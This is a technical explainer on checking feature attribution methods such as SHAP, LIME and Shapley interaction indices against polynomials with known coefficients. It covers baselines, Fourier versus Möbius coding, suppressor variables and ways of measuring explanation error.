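# Testing attribution methods on low-degree polynomials with known coefficients

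## What is an attribution method, and why test it on a polynomial?

An attribution method explains one of a model's outputs by assigning numbers to the model's input features. For example, if a neural network takes a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive, the features are the words of the review, and the method gives each word a number for how far it moved that probability up or down. Some methods also give numbers to groups of features, since two words can have an effect together that neither has alone. People widely use these methods to debug models and to make scientific discoveries (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*).

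It is hard to tell whether an attribution method's scores are right for a trained network, because nobody knows the true contributions. Researchers therefore also test these methods on small polynomials whose coefficients they chose themselves.

### Removing features

Many attribution methods remove features and record how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 of these removal-based methods and found that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which quantity it tracks (such as the prediction or the prediction error), and how it summarizes the results.

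*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive test signals, A, B and C. The accompanying explanation assigns weights of 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. The doctor wonders what the dose would be for a patient with A and B but not C. Adding the weights for A and B gives 2 units, but the system recommends 3 for that patient.

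The example fixes two outputs, 4 with all three signals and 3 without C. Suppose that the other six are as follows:

| Features kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of insulin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

This table is a coalition function, usually written v(S), where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) might be the profit a group of employees makes when only those in S come to work. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the table has 8 entries here and would have 65,536 for an image cut into 16 patches.

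Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so a removed feature has to be replaced with some value. The simplest replacement is a baseline, a fixed value such as 0 or the feature's average. Lin and colleagues describe two alternatives that average the output over many replacement values. One draws the values from the feature's overall distribution (the marginal distribution), and the other draws them only from cases with similar values for the remaining features (the conditional distribution). For example, if a patient's height is removed but their weight is kept, the first method draws heights from all patients and the second from patients of about that weight.

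The choice changes v, and therefore everything a method computes from v. In the insulin example, "without C" could mean that test C came back negative or that nobody ran it, and a model may well recommend different doses in the two cases. Some models may have no input that represents absence. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) concludes that attribution against a baseline may be the wrong tool for them.

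### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Even with all eight outputs known, there remains the job of boiling them down to one number per feature. The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for games in 1953. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so take the average over all orders. For the insulin table there are six:

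| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and here they reproduce the weights in the doctor's explanation. Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, but many of them lead to the same comparison, and collecting these gives the usual formula:

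φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the size of S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket is the share of feature orders in which the features before i are exactly those in S. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features. For C, the sum is 3/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 1/3 = 2, as in the table.

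Shapley values sum to the output for the full input minus the output with everything removed, here 4 − 0, a property called efficiency. They also give equal credit to features that behave alike (A and B above) and no credit to a feature that never changes the output. When two games are added together, their Shapley values add too. Covert and colleagues list these among the properties that distinguish the Shapley value from every other way of dividing the total. None of these properties guarantees the doctor a correct answer about the patient without C. The values sum to the change in output when all the features are removed, but they can give the wrong change when only some are removed, as they do here.

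SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, applies this rule to models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, which removes the other features by averaging over their conditional distribution. Because that expectation is difficult to compute, they offer two simplifications. If the features are independent, the missing values can be drawn from their overall distribution, and if the model is also linear, they can be replaced with their averages. The name SHAP therefore covers several coalition functions, and two correct SHAP calculations can give different results because they remove features differently.

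LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from curve fitting. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by a string of ones, one for each feature that is present, and then generate altered copies in which some of the ones have become zeros. They run the model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally they fit a linear function to the outputs, and its coefficients are the explanation. In the notation of coalition functions, and with an intercept b₀, LIME looks for the numbers b₀, b₁, …, bₙ that minimise

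Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − b₀ − (sum of bᵢ over the features i in S) ]²

where π(S) is the weight of the copy that keeps the features in S. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in the explanation, so that a person can read it. They first pick out that many features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen ones by ordinary least squares.

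Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME fit returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the cap and uses a particular set of weights. The resulting procedure is known as Kernel SHAP. With three features, the fit has to match the output exactly when all features are present and when all are absent, and the six cases in between count equally. Covert and colleagues worked out what other weights give. For the insulin table, a fit with all the weight on the full input and the three inputs that lack one feature returns 1, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, while a fit with all the weight on the empty input and the three inputs with a single feature returns 1, 1 and 3.

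### Why a polynomial has an answer key

So for the same model, patient and way of removing features, feature C is worth 1, 2 or 3 units of insulin. All three numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things: the effect of removing C first, its average contribution over all orders, and the effect of adding it first. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which properties one prefers an explanation to have. Such conflicts are also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

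Using a polynomial avoids this problem, or at least makes the question better posed. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If we give an attribution method 2x₁ + 3x₂ as a black box, we would hope to get 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second. We can check this by hand, without training data or a network whose workings are in doubt.

Testing a method against known coefficients assumes that an explanation should recover them. A Shapley value is a share of a total, and Shapley did not design it to estimate a coefficient. A method can therefore miss the coefficients and still correctly compute what it was designed to compute. The coefficients also depend on whether the formula represents removed and kept features as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. A miss on a polynomial is a reason to look for the cause, which may be the method or the convention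 used in the test.

This literature uses "order" in two senses, and the tests depend on how they relate. The order of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, so 2x₁ + 3x₂ has order one, and adding the pair term 5x₁x₂ raises it to two. The order of an explanation is the size of the largest group of features that gets its own number. For three features, LIME as described above and SHAP give first-order explanations with three numbers, while a second-order explanation has six, one for each feature and one for each pair. People can ask for a first-order explanation of a second-order polynomial, and they do the equivalent whenever they run SHAP on a neural network. Such an explanation has no separate numbers for the pair terms, so whatever those terms add to the output is either included in the numbers for single features or left out.

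### The test by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues built their test around the doctor's problem. They want an explanation that holds up when features go missing as well as for the full input, and they note that most attribution methods concentrate on the full input alone. Their test functions have three variables, each of which is either −1 or +1, where −1 stands for a removed feature and +1 for a kept one. The first function has order one:

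f₁ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4

The second adds a term for each pair:

f₂ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4 − x₁x₂/5 + x₁x₃/6 − x₂x₃/7

Squared terms would be pointless here, since the square of −1 and the square of +1 are both 1. All the coefficients differ in size, which makes it easy to spot a number that has landed in the wrong place. With three two-valued variables there are only eight possible inputs, and the true outputs fit in a small table:

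| x₁, x₂, x₃ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −0.417 | −0.593 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +0.083 | −0.140 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1.083 | −0.574 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −0.583 | −0.693 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +0.583 | +0.474 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1.083 | +1.593 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.083 | −0.307 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +0.417 | +0.240 |

The researchers worked out by hand what seven methods return for these functions. Two are LIME and SHAP, and three others, the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap, extend the Shapley value to groups of features. The last two, Harmonica and Low-degree, estimate the coefficients of a polynomial whose variables are −1 or +1 from the outputs at randomly drawn inputs. Low-degree estimates each coefficient separately by averaging, and Harmonica estimates them all at once with a lasso regression. The researchers have a stake in the outcome, but their calculations are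 small enough for an outsider to repeat easily. The new methods they propose are based on Harmonica, which one of them, Yang Yuan, had developed earlier with Elad Hazan and Adam Klivans.

A list of attributions does not by itself predict any output, so Zhang and colleagues turn each method's attributions into a surrogate, a simple polynomial with the attributions as its coefficients. The attribution for feature 1 multiplies x₁, the attribution for the pair of features 1 and 2 multiplies x₁x₂, and so on. They then evaluate the surrogate at all eight inputs and compare the results with the true outputs, entering a check mark where the two agree and the surrogate's value where they do not. Every method gives a first-order explanation of f₁. For f₂, LIME and SHAP still do, while the other five methods give second-order explanations.

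Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they added the surrogate for the Shapley-type methods themselves, because the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley Taylor index did not specify how to predict outputs at neighbouring inputs. The appendix with the hand calculations also does not name the baseline used for its SHAP values. Reading −1 as "removed" suggests a baseline of −1, but 0 is also a natural choice because it is the average of the two values each variable can take.

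### Why three variables are enough to learn from

We can learn a lot about Shapley-type methods from two toy functions, even though the methods are meant for networks with thousands of inputs, because these methods are linear in the function they explain.

The argument has two steps. First, fix the input and the way of removing features. If a function is the sum of two others, its coalition function is the sum of theirs, and doubling the function doubles every entry in the table. This holds for a fixed baseline and also when removal means averaging over stand-in values, since an average of sums is the sum of the averages. Second, the Shapley formula multiplies each entry of the table by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights depend on the size of the group and never on the model. Lin and colleagues write the Shapley value, the simple leave-one-out comparison and several other summaries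 in this form, as fixed tables of weights applied to the outputs for all the feature sets. Together the two steps give, for each feature i,

φᵢ(f₂) = ½ φᵢ(x₁) − ⅓ φᵢ(x₂) + ¼ φᵢ(x₃) − ⅕ φᵢ(x₁x₂) + ⅙ φᵢ(x₁x₃) − ⅐ φᵢ(x₂x₃)

We can work out the Shapley values for f₂ from those of its six terms. The kept and removed values are the same for every variable here, so terms such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ differ only in their labels. We therefore need to calculate them for only one pair term and one single-variable term, then scale the results by the coefficients ½, −⅓ and so on.

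This also applies to functions that weren't written as polynomials. Any function of variables that take only the values −1 and +1 equals some polynomial in them, a standard fact that Zhang and colleagues rely on throughout. For a fixed input, a removal-based method uses only the model's outputs with features kept or removed. Those outputs are a function of this kind, with one variable per feature, even when the model is a deep network with real-valued inputs. A network's polynomial may have very many terms, some of them joining many features, but a linear method treats each term as it would if that term were the whole function.

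LIME has this property only under some conditions. A plain weighted least-squares fit is linear in the outputs, so the argument applies to LIME when it runs without a cap on the number of features and uses the same altered copies each time. With a cap, the lasso selects which features to keep, and adding a term to the function can change that selection. The lasso penalty in Harmonica breaks exact linearity in the same way. Low-degree only takes averages, so it is linear as long as the random inputs stay the same.

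## What counts as the correct answer, and how is the error measured?

Even when the coefficients are known, the correct attribution depends on how it is defined. Even a single linear term has three possible correct values, and LIME and SHAP estimate different ones.

### Three numbers for one linear term

Suppose a model predicts hourly wages in dollars, and one of its terms is 3x, where x is a person's years of experience. The person whose wage we want explained has 10 years of experience, and the average in the data is 8. The candidates are:

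- the coefficient b, which is 3: one more year adds 3 dollars;
- the contribution b·x, which is 30: the term adds 30 dollars to this person's predicted wage;
- the centred contribution b·(x − mean), which is 6: the term adds 6 dollars more than it would for someone with average experience.

The coefficient is the same for everybody, but the contribution and the centred contribution depend on the person. For a colleague with 7 years of experience, the contribution is 21 and the centred contribution is −3, even though experience raises wages in this model.

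SHAP's target is the centred contribution. If SHAP replaces removed features with their averages, adding experience to any set of features changes a linear model's output by 3 × (10 − 8) = 6. The change is the same whatever order the features are added in, so the Shapley value is also 6.

The correct answer for LIME depends on the version. The version in the previous section represents each feature as 1 if kept and 0 if removed, so each coefficient measures the change in output when a feature goes from removed to kept. For a linear model that change is b·(x − baseline), which equals SHAP's value if the baseline is the average. For tables of numbers, LIME commonly standardises each feature by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then fits slopes to the standardised values. If the true coefficient of experience is 3 dollars per year and its standard deviation is 4 years,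 a perfect fit gives 3 × 4 = 12 dollars per standard deviation.

So two methods that both describe this term correctly can return 6 and 12, and a grader who expects 3 will fail them both. The grader would also pass SHAP by accident for a person with 9 years of experience, because 3 × (9 − 8) is 3. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object to two 2020 studies on these grounds. They say that Crabbe and colleagues and Lakkaraju and colleagues took the coefficients of a linear regression as the exact contributions and scored explainers such as LIME and SHAP against them.

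They fix this by converting everything to plain contributions before comparing. For LIME, they divide each slope by the feature's standard deviation and multiply by the feature's value, which gives 12 / 4 × 10 = 30 for the wage term. They also shift LIME's intercept, since standardising moved the zero point. For SHAP, they add back the average contribution that SHAP subtracted, which gives 6 + 3 × 8 = 30. Both methods now agree with the model, and any disagreement that remains after conversion is a real error.

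The functions in the test by Zhang and colleagues partly hide this problem because their variables only take the values −1 and +1. When x is +1, the coefficient and the contribution are equal. The centred contribution equals them too if we measure from 0, the average of the two values. If we measure from −1, the value that stands for a removed feature, the centred contribution is b·(1 − (−1)), or twice the coefficient. For a linear function, measuring from −1 instead of 0 only doubles every number, but with pair terms the change is no longer a uniform doubling.

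### One polynomial, two sets of coefficients

The test functions write removed and kept features as −1 and +1 (±1 coding). A coalition function suggests 0/1 coding instead, with z = 0 and z = 1. The two are related by x = 2z − 1, and we can substitute this into any polynomial. A linear term becomes

b·x = 2b·z − b

and a pair term becomes

c·x₁x₂ = c(2z₁ − 1)(2z₂ − 1) = 4c·z₁z₂ − 2c·z₁ − 2c·z₂ + c.

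The linear term only doubles and leaves a constant behind. The pair term also leaves something behind in the coefficients of z₁ and z₂. For the second variable of f₂, which has the coefficient −1/3 and appears in pair terms with coefficients −1/5 and −1/7, the new coefficient is therefore

2(−1/3) − 2(−1/5) − 2(−1/7) = −0.667 + 0.400 + 0.286 = 0.019.

Doing this for every term gives the table below. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the 0/1 column, which is calculated here from the substitution.

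| Term of f₂ | ±1 coding (Fourier coefficient) | 0/1 coding (Möbius coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | −0.593 |
| feature 1 | 0.500 | 1.067 |
| feature 2 | −0.333 | 0.019 |
| feature 3 | 0.250 | 0.452 |
| features 1 and 2 | −0.200 | −0.800 |
| features 1 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| features 2 and 3 | −0.143 | −0.571 |

Both columns describe the same function. For example, with features 1 and 2 kept and feature 3 removed, the 0/1 column gives −0.593 + 1.067 + 0.019 − 0.800 = −0.307, which is the output of f₂ at (+1, +1, −1). But the coefficient of feature 2 is slightly positive in the 0/1 column and clearly negative in the other.

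The outputs of f₂ show why. Switching feature 2 from removed to kept changes the output by +0.019 if the other two features are absent, −0.553 if only feature 3 is present, −0.781 if only feature 1 is present, and −1.353 if both are present. The Möbius coefficient is the first of these changes, so it measures only the small effect of feature 2 on its own. The four changes average −0.667, and the Fourier coefficient is half that average, so it also includes the larger decreases that occur when other features are present.

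The same distinction holds for groups of any size. The Möbius coefficient of a group S uses only the outputs for S and its subsets:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over all L contained in S.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, write this as a discrete derivative of v at the empty set, meaning the joint effect of adding the members of S when nothing else is there. The Fourier coefficient uses all 2ⁿ outputs:

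f̂(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ f(x) × (product of the xᵢ with i in S), summed over all inputs x.

To convert from one to the other, we expand the products as above and collect terms:

m(T) = 2^|T| Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f̂(S), summed over all S that contain T,

f̂(S) = Σ 2^(−|T|) m(T), summed over all T that contain S.

For feature 2, the second formula gives 0.019/2 − 0.800/4 − 0.571/4 = −0.333, as it should. Both sums run over the group itself and the larger groups that contain it, so a coefficient changes by more than a scale factor only if one of those larger groups also has a nonzero coefficient. The highest-order terms have no such larger groups, so they are only rescaled. In f₂, all three pair coefficients are multiplied by 4, keeping their signs and relative sizes.

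The column a grader should use depends on the baseline as well as on the method. Suppose we explain the input (+1, +1, +1) and replace removed features with 0 instead of −1. Each variable is then 1 if kept and 0 if removed, so x equals z, and the coalition function has the same coefficients as the formula for f₂. A method that correctly returns Möbius coefficients will give −0.333 for feature 2 with a baseline of 0, and 0.019 with a baseline of −1. None of the eight test inputs contains the value 0, but we can still evaluate the polynomial there.

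### The suppressor objection

A more radical criticism is that a model's coefficients are the wrong ground truth, whichever coding we choose. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised it for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field had been reading the weights of linear models as maps of brain activity.

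Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a minimal example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The task is to predict a signal z that is either −1 or +1. The first feature measures the signal plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second measures the noise alone, x₂ = η. For example, x₁ could come from a microphone in front of a speaker and x₂ from one next to the air conditioner. A model that had only x₂ could do no better than guess, but the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly because the noise cancels. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ gets as much weight as x₁ even though it is unrelated to z. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

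When Wilming and colleagues judge explanations, they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target in the data. By this definition, the correct attribution for x₂ is zero, and a method that recovers the model's coefficients perfectly gives the wrong answer.

They then work through a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier has weights

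w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²).

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the weights are 0.85 and −0.53. Reading the gradient, setting a weight to zero, shuffling a feature's values and plotting the average output against a feature all give the suppressor some importance whenever c is not zero. One method in the comparison, the pattern transform from the 2014 paper, gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. It multiplies the weights by the covariances between the features, so it measures how each input varies with the model's output rather than how the model combines its inputs.

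In the two-microphone example, SHAP can still assign credit to the suppressor, x₂, even when it removes features using the data's conditional distribution. The expected output is 0 when no features are known or when only x₂ is known, E[z | x₁] when only x₁ is known, and z when both are known. Adding x₂ therefore changes the expected output by 0 if it is added first and by z − E[z | x₁] if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, (z − E[z | x₁])/2. If z is 1 and E[z | x₁] is 0.6, x₂ gets 0.2. It gets zero only when x₁ alone determines z.

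*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this in causal terms. The signal and the noise both influence x₁, which makes x₁ a collider, a variable with two causes. Even if the causes are unrelated, once we know the collider's value, learning one cause tells us something about the other. If the first microphone reads high and the air conditioner is quiet, the speaker must be loud. This effect is called collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* treats it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

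The consequences matter most to people who use a model to learn about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before deciding which brain tissue to remove. A sensor that only helps to cancel noise would be a bad guide. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that acting on advice derived from such attributions may change the model's output without changing the target. It also argues that a protected attribute can receive a high score even if the model doesn't use it for prediction, since the model may only be removing related variance from other features. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in images. A watermark can receive a high score because it helps the model suppress noise or because the model uses it as a shortcut to the label, and attributions alone cannot tell the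 two cases apart.

The reply is that tests on polynomials concern the model, not the world. A polynomial such as x₁ − x₂ has no external target to predict. If x₂ rises by one, the output falls by one, and a method that returned zero for x₂ would be wrong about that effect. The results of Wilming and colleagues can even be read as supporting this reply. Under their formulas, with the numbers above, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the informative feature, so the model depends on the suppressor. Part of the dispute is about the word "use". If changing a protected attribute changes the prediction while everything else stays fixed, then in one valid sense the model uses the attribute, whatever the reason.

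I find this reply convincing for the polynomial tests, and there are two further points in its favour.

The suppressor problem cannot arise in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, because they weight all eight inputs equally, which makes the variables uncorrelated. The covariance between xᵢ and the output is then exactly the Fourier coefficient of xᵢ, so the pattern transform and the coefficients agree. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tries to remove correlations between features in image data by transforming the features, on the hypothesis that explanations will then match the informative features better.

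The data-based definition can also miss features that matter through pair terms. Take y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Whatever the value of x₁, y is −1 half of the time, so x₁ has no association with y. The same is true of x₂. Under the definition, neither feature is important, although together they determine y completely. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which introduced the definition, used linear data and left definitions for non-linear cases to later work. Wilming and colleagues call the definition tentative.

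The objection still applies to trained models, whose features do correlate. A method that recovers every coefficient of every test polynomial can still mislead a surgeon who uses it to interpret such a model.

### Measuring the error

Once we have chosen the correct answer, we need a way to say how far off a method is. The most direct measure is coefficient error, the distance between the true coefficients and those of the surrogate g:

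D_p(f, g) = ( Σ |f̂(S) − ĝ(S)|^p )^(1/p), summed over all groups S.

Zhang and colleagues define a formula for Fourier coefficients and use it to measure how much two explanations differ. The formula also works for Möbius coefficients but gives different results.

Explanation error compares outputs instead:

I_p(f, g) = ( Σ μ(x) |f(x) − g(x)|^p )^(1/p), summed over all inputs x.

Here μ(x) is the weight of input x, and the weights sum to 1. With p = 2 this is the root mean squared error, and with p = 1 the average absolute error. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of inputs where the surrogate is off by at least 0.1. In their experiments, all inputs with at most r features removed have equal weight, and the rest have zero weight. They call r the radius.

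A first-order explanation of a second-order function will have some explanation error however good it is. The truthful gap subtracts this unavoidable part. Let C be the groups that the explanation may use, for example the single features and the constant, and let V be all the functions that we can build from them. Then

T(f, g) = ‖f − g‖² − (the smallest ‖f − v‖² for any v in V),

where ‖f − g‖² is the mean squared difference over all inputs with equal weights. For a surrogate g from V this equals Σ (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))², summed only over the groups in C. A gap of zero means that g is the best possible surrogate of its kind, and Zhang and colleagues then call it truthful.

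The insulin example from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. The variables A, B and C each equal 1 if the patient has the corresponding signal and 0 otherwise. We compare three surrogates: one that uses the Shapley values, one fit to the full input and the three inputs that lack one signal, and one fit to all eight inputs by least squares.

| Surrogate | Exact matches out of 8 | Explanation error, radius 1 | Explanation error, all inputs | Truthful gap |
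|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + 2C | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| 1 + A + B + C | 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.3125 |
| 0.25 + A + B + 2C | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

The Shapley values match the most outputs exactly, which is the measure used in the tables of check marks. The least-squares fit ranks last on that measure because it misses every output by at least a quarter of a unit, but it has the lowest explanation error over all inputs. The second surrogate is the best choice for a doctor who only wants to know what happens when one signal is missing, because it is exact for all such patients, even though it is the worst of the three overall.

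The Shapley surrogate has a mean squared error of 0.25. Its truthful gap accounts for 0.0625 of this, and joint effects that no first-order explanation can express account for the other 0.1875. In this example, the truthful gap comes entirely from the intercept. The Shapley surrogate and the least-squares fit both give A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2, so comparing only the attributions would show no difference between them.

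Coefficient error and explanation error are sometimes equal. Zhang and colleagues show that I₂ = D₂ for Fourier coefficients when p = 2 and all inputs have equal weight. This follows from Parseval's identity, which holds because different products of ±1 variables are uncorrelated, so the squared errors in the coefficients add with no cross terms. The equality fails for Möbius coefficients because products of 0/1 variables are correlated.

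The failure can reverse the ranking of two surrogates. Suppose one has the coefficient of x₁ wrong by 0.3 and the other has the coefficient of x₁x₂ wrong by 0.2, with everything else correct. In ±1 coding, the coefficient errors are 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the explanation errors, so the second surrogate is better. In 0/1 coding, the first mistake becomes 0.6z₁ − 0.3, a coefficient error of 0.67, and the second becomes 0.8z₁z₂ − 0.4z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 0.2, a coefficient error of 1. The first surrogate now looks better, although the predictions of both surrogates are the same in either coding.

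Carmichael and Scheirer treat the model's contributions and the explainer's as vectors, a and e, and compare them using two measures. Euclidean distance, √Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ)², measures the size of the disagreement. Cosine distance, 1 − Σaᵢeᵢ / (‖a‖·‖e‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a, depends only on the vectors' directions. Suppose the true contributions are 2 and 3. An explainer that returns 4 and 6 has a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 3.61. One that returns 3 and 2 has a cosine distance of 0.08 and a Euclidean distance of 1.41. The first is perfect by cosine distance although it doubles every contribution, while the second is better by Euclidean distance although it puts the features in the wrong order. When Carmichael and Scheirer compared LIME with MAPLE, a method that fits local linear models with the help of a random forest, the ranking of the two also reversed between the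 measures. Gevaert and Saeys cite other studies in which quality metrics disagree about the best explanation.

Pair terms need one more convention, because a first-order explainer has no number to compare with the contribution of x₁x₂. Carmichael and Scheirer group the terms of the model and of the explanation that share features, and compare the sums within each group. If the model contains only x₁x₂, they add the explainer's numbers for features 1 and 2 and compare the total with the contribution of the pair. This doesn't test how the explainer divides the total between the two features. If one term in the model contains all the features, all the terms fall into one group, and any explainer with the right total gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the groups of features in the explanation match those in the model.

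## Do the methods recover the coefficients of a first-order polynomial?

The methods recover the coefficients of the first-order test function, f₁ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven methods reproduce the output of f₁ at all eight inputs. However, the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap all reduce to the Shapley value when they assign numbers only to single features, so four of the seven results, including the one for the Shapley value itself, repeat the same calculation.

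### Why f₁ is easy

As in the wage example, adding feature i to a linear function changes only its own term, and by the same amount whichever features are already there. Its Shapley value is therefore

φᵢ = bᵢ(xᵢ − baselineᵢ).

If we remove features by averaging over their overall distribution, the feature's average takes the place of the baseline.

For the input (+1, +1, +1) and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/2, −1/3 and 1/4, and the surrogate is f₁ itself. With a baseline of −1, the Shapley values are twice as large, and the output with everything removed is −0.417. Together these also describe f₁ perfectly, but only if the surrogate's variables are coded as 0 or 1. If we multiply the Shapley values by variables coded as −1 or +1, the surrogate becomes 2f₁(x) − 0.417, which is right for (+1, +1, +1) and wrong for the other seven inputs. SHAP's check marks therefore depend on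 a baseline that fits the surrogate's coding.

LIME minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, which cannot be negative. For a linear function, the true coefficients make every error zero, so they minimise the sum whatever the weights are. In the insulin example, different weights gave feature C a value of 1, 2 or 3, but on f₁ they all give the same answer. The only requirement is that the copies with positive weight determine the function. There are four unknowns, an intercept and three coefficients, so the full input and the three inputs that each lack one feature are enough. The same argument applies to Kernel SHAP, which is also a weighted fit.

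Low-degree estimates the coefficient bᵢ of xᵢ by averaging f₁(x)·xᵢ. Over all eight inputs, the product of two different variables averages 0 and the square of a variable averages 1, so only bᵢ remains. Averaging over a random sample of inputs gives bᵢ only approximately.

Harmonica reproduces f₁ exactly only if its lasso penalty is zero, so its check marks slightly overstate its accuracy. If we fit f₁ on the eight inputs with a penalty of strength λ, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/16. With λ = 1.6, the coefficients are 0.4, −0.233 and 0.15 instead of 0.5, −0.333 and 0.25.

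### LIME's penalties

LIME has the same problem when it minimises anything in addition to the squared error. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes ridge regression as LIME's default. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, so LIME can return smaller coefficients even if they fit worse.

In LIME's 0/1 coding, the true coefficients of f₁ are 1, −2/3 and 1/2. A ridge fit to the eight inputs, with equal weights and λ = 1, shrinks each of them by a third, to 0.67, −0.44 and 0.33. With 5,000 copies instead of eight, the same penalty shrinks them by less than 0.1%. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves more generally that if LIME works with the original feature values, it recovers the coefficients of a linear function as the number of copies grows, because the default penalty stays fixed.

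However, the penalty's effect depends on the total weight of the copies, not their number. If a narrow kernel gives 5,000 copies a combined weight of only 8, the penalty again removes at least a third of each coefficient.

Capping the number of features causes larger errors. If we limit LIME to two features for f₁, the lasso drops x₃, which has the smallest coefficient. The final least-squares fit recovers the other two coefficients, but with equal weights the surrogate is off by 0.25 on all eight outputs.

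### Binning

The previous section described a version of LIME that fits slopes to standardised features. The default version for tables of numbers cuts each feature into bins instead. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this version as it stood in April 2022. It works as follows:

1. Split each feature at its quartiles, which gives four bins.
2. To make an altered copy, pick a bin at random for each feature and draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
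3. For each feature, record a 1 if the copy falls in the same bin as the original input and a 0 if it does not.
4. Weight the copies by their closeness to the original and fit a linear function to the ones and zeros.

The fitted coefficient compares copies inside the person's bin with copies outside it. For a linear function and many copies, it equals

b × (average value in the person's bin − average value in the other three bins).

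This is not a slope. Take the wage model from the previous section, in which each year of experience adds 3 dollars to the hourly wage. Suppose that experience follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 4. The quartiles are then 5.3, 8 and 10.7 years, and without a penalty LIME returns the following:

| Years of experience | Centred contribution, in dollars | LIME with quartile bins, in dollars |
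|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | −5.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 11 | 9 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 36 | 20.3 |

LIME's numbers are a coarse version of the centred contribution. Everyone in the top quarter gets 20.3, whether they have 11 or 20 years of experience, but someone with 10 years gets 5.2. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the explanation stays the same until the input crosses a bin edge, then jumps, because it depends only on the bins.

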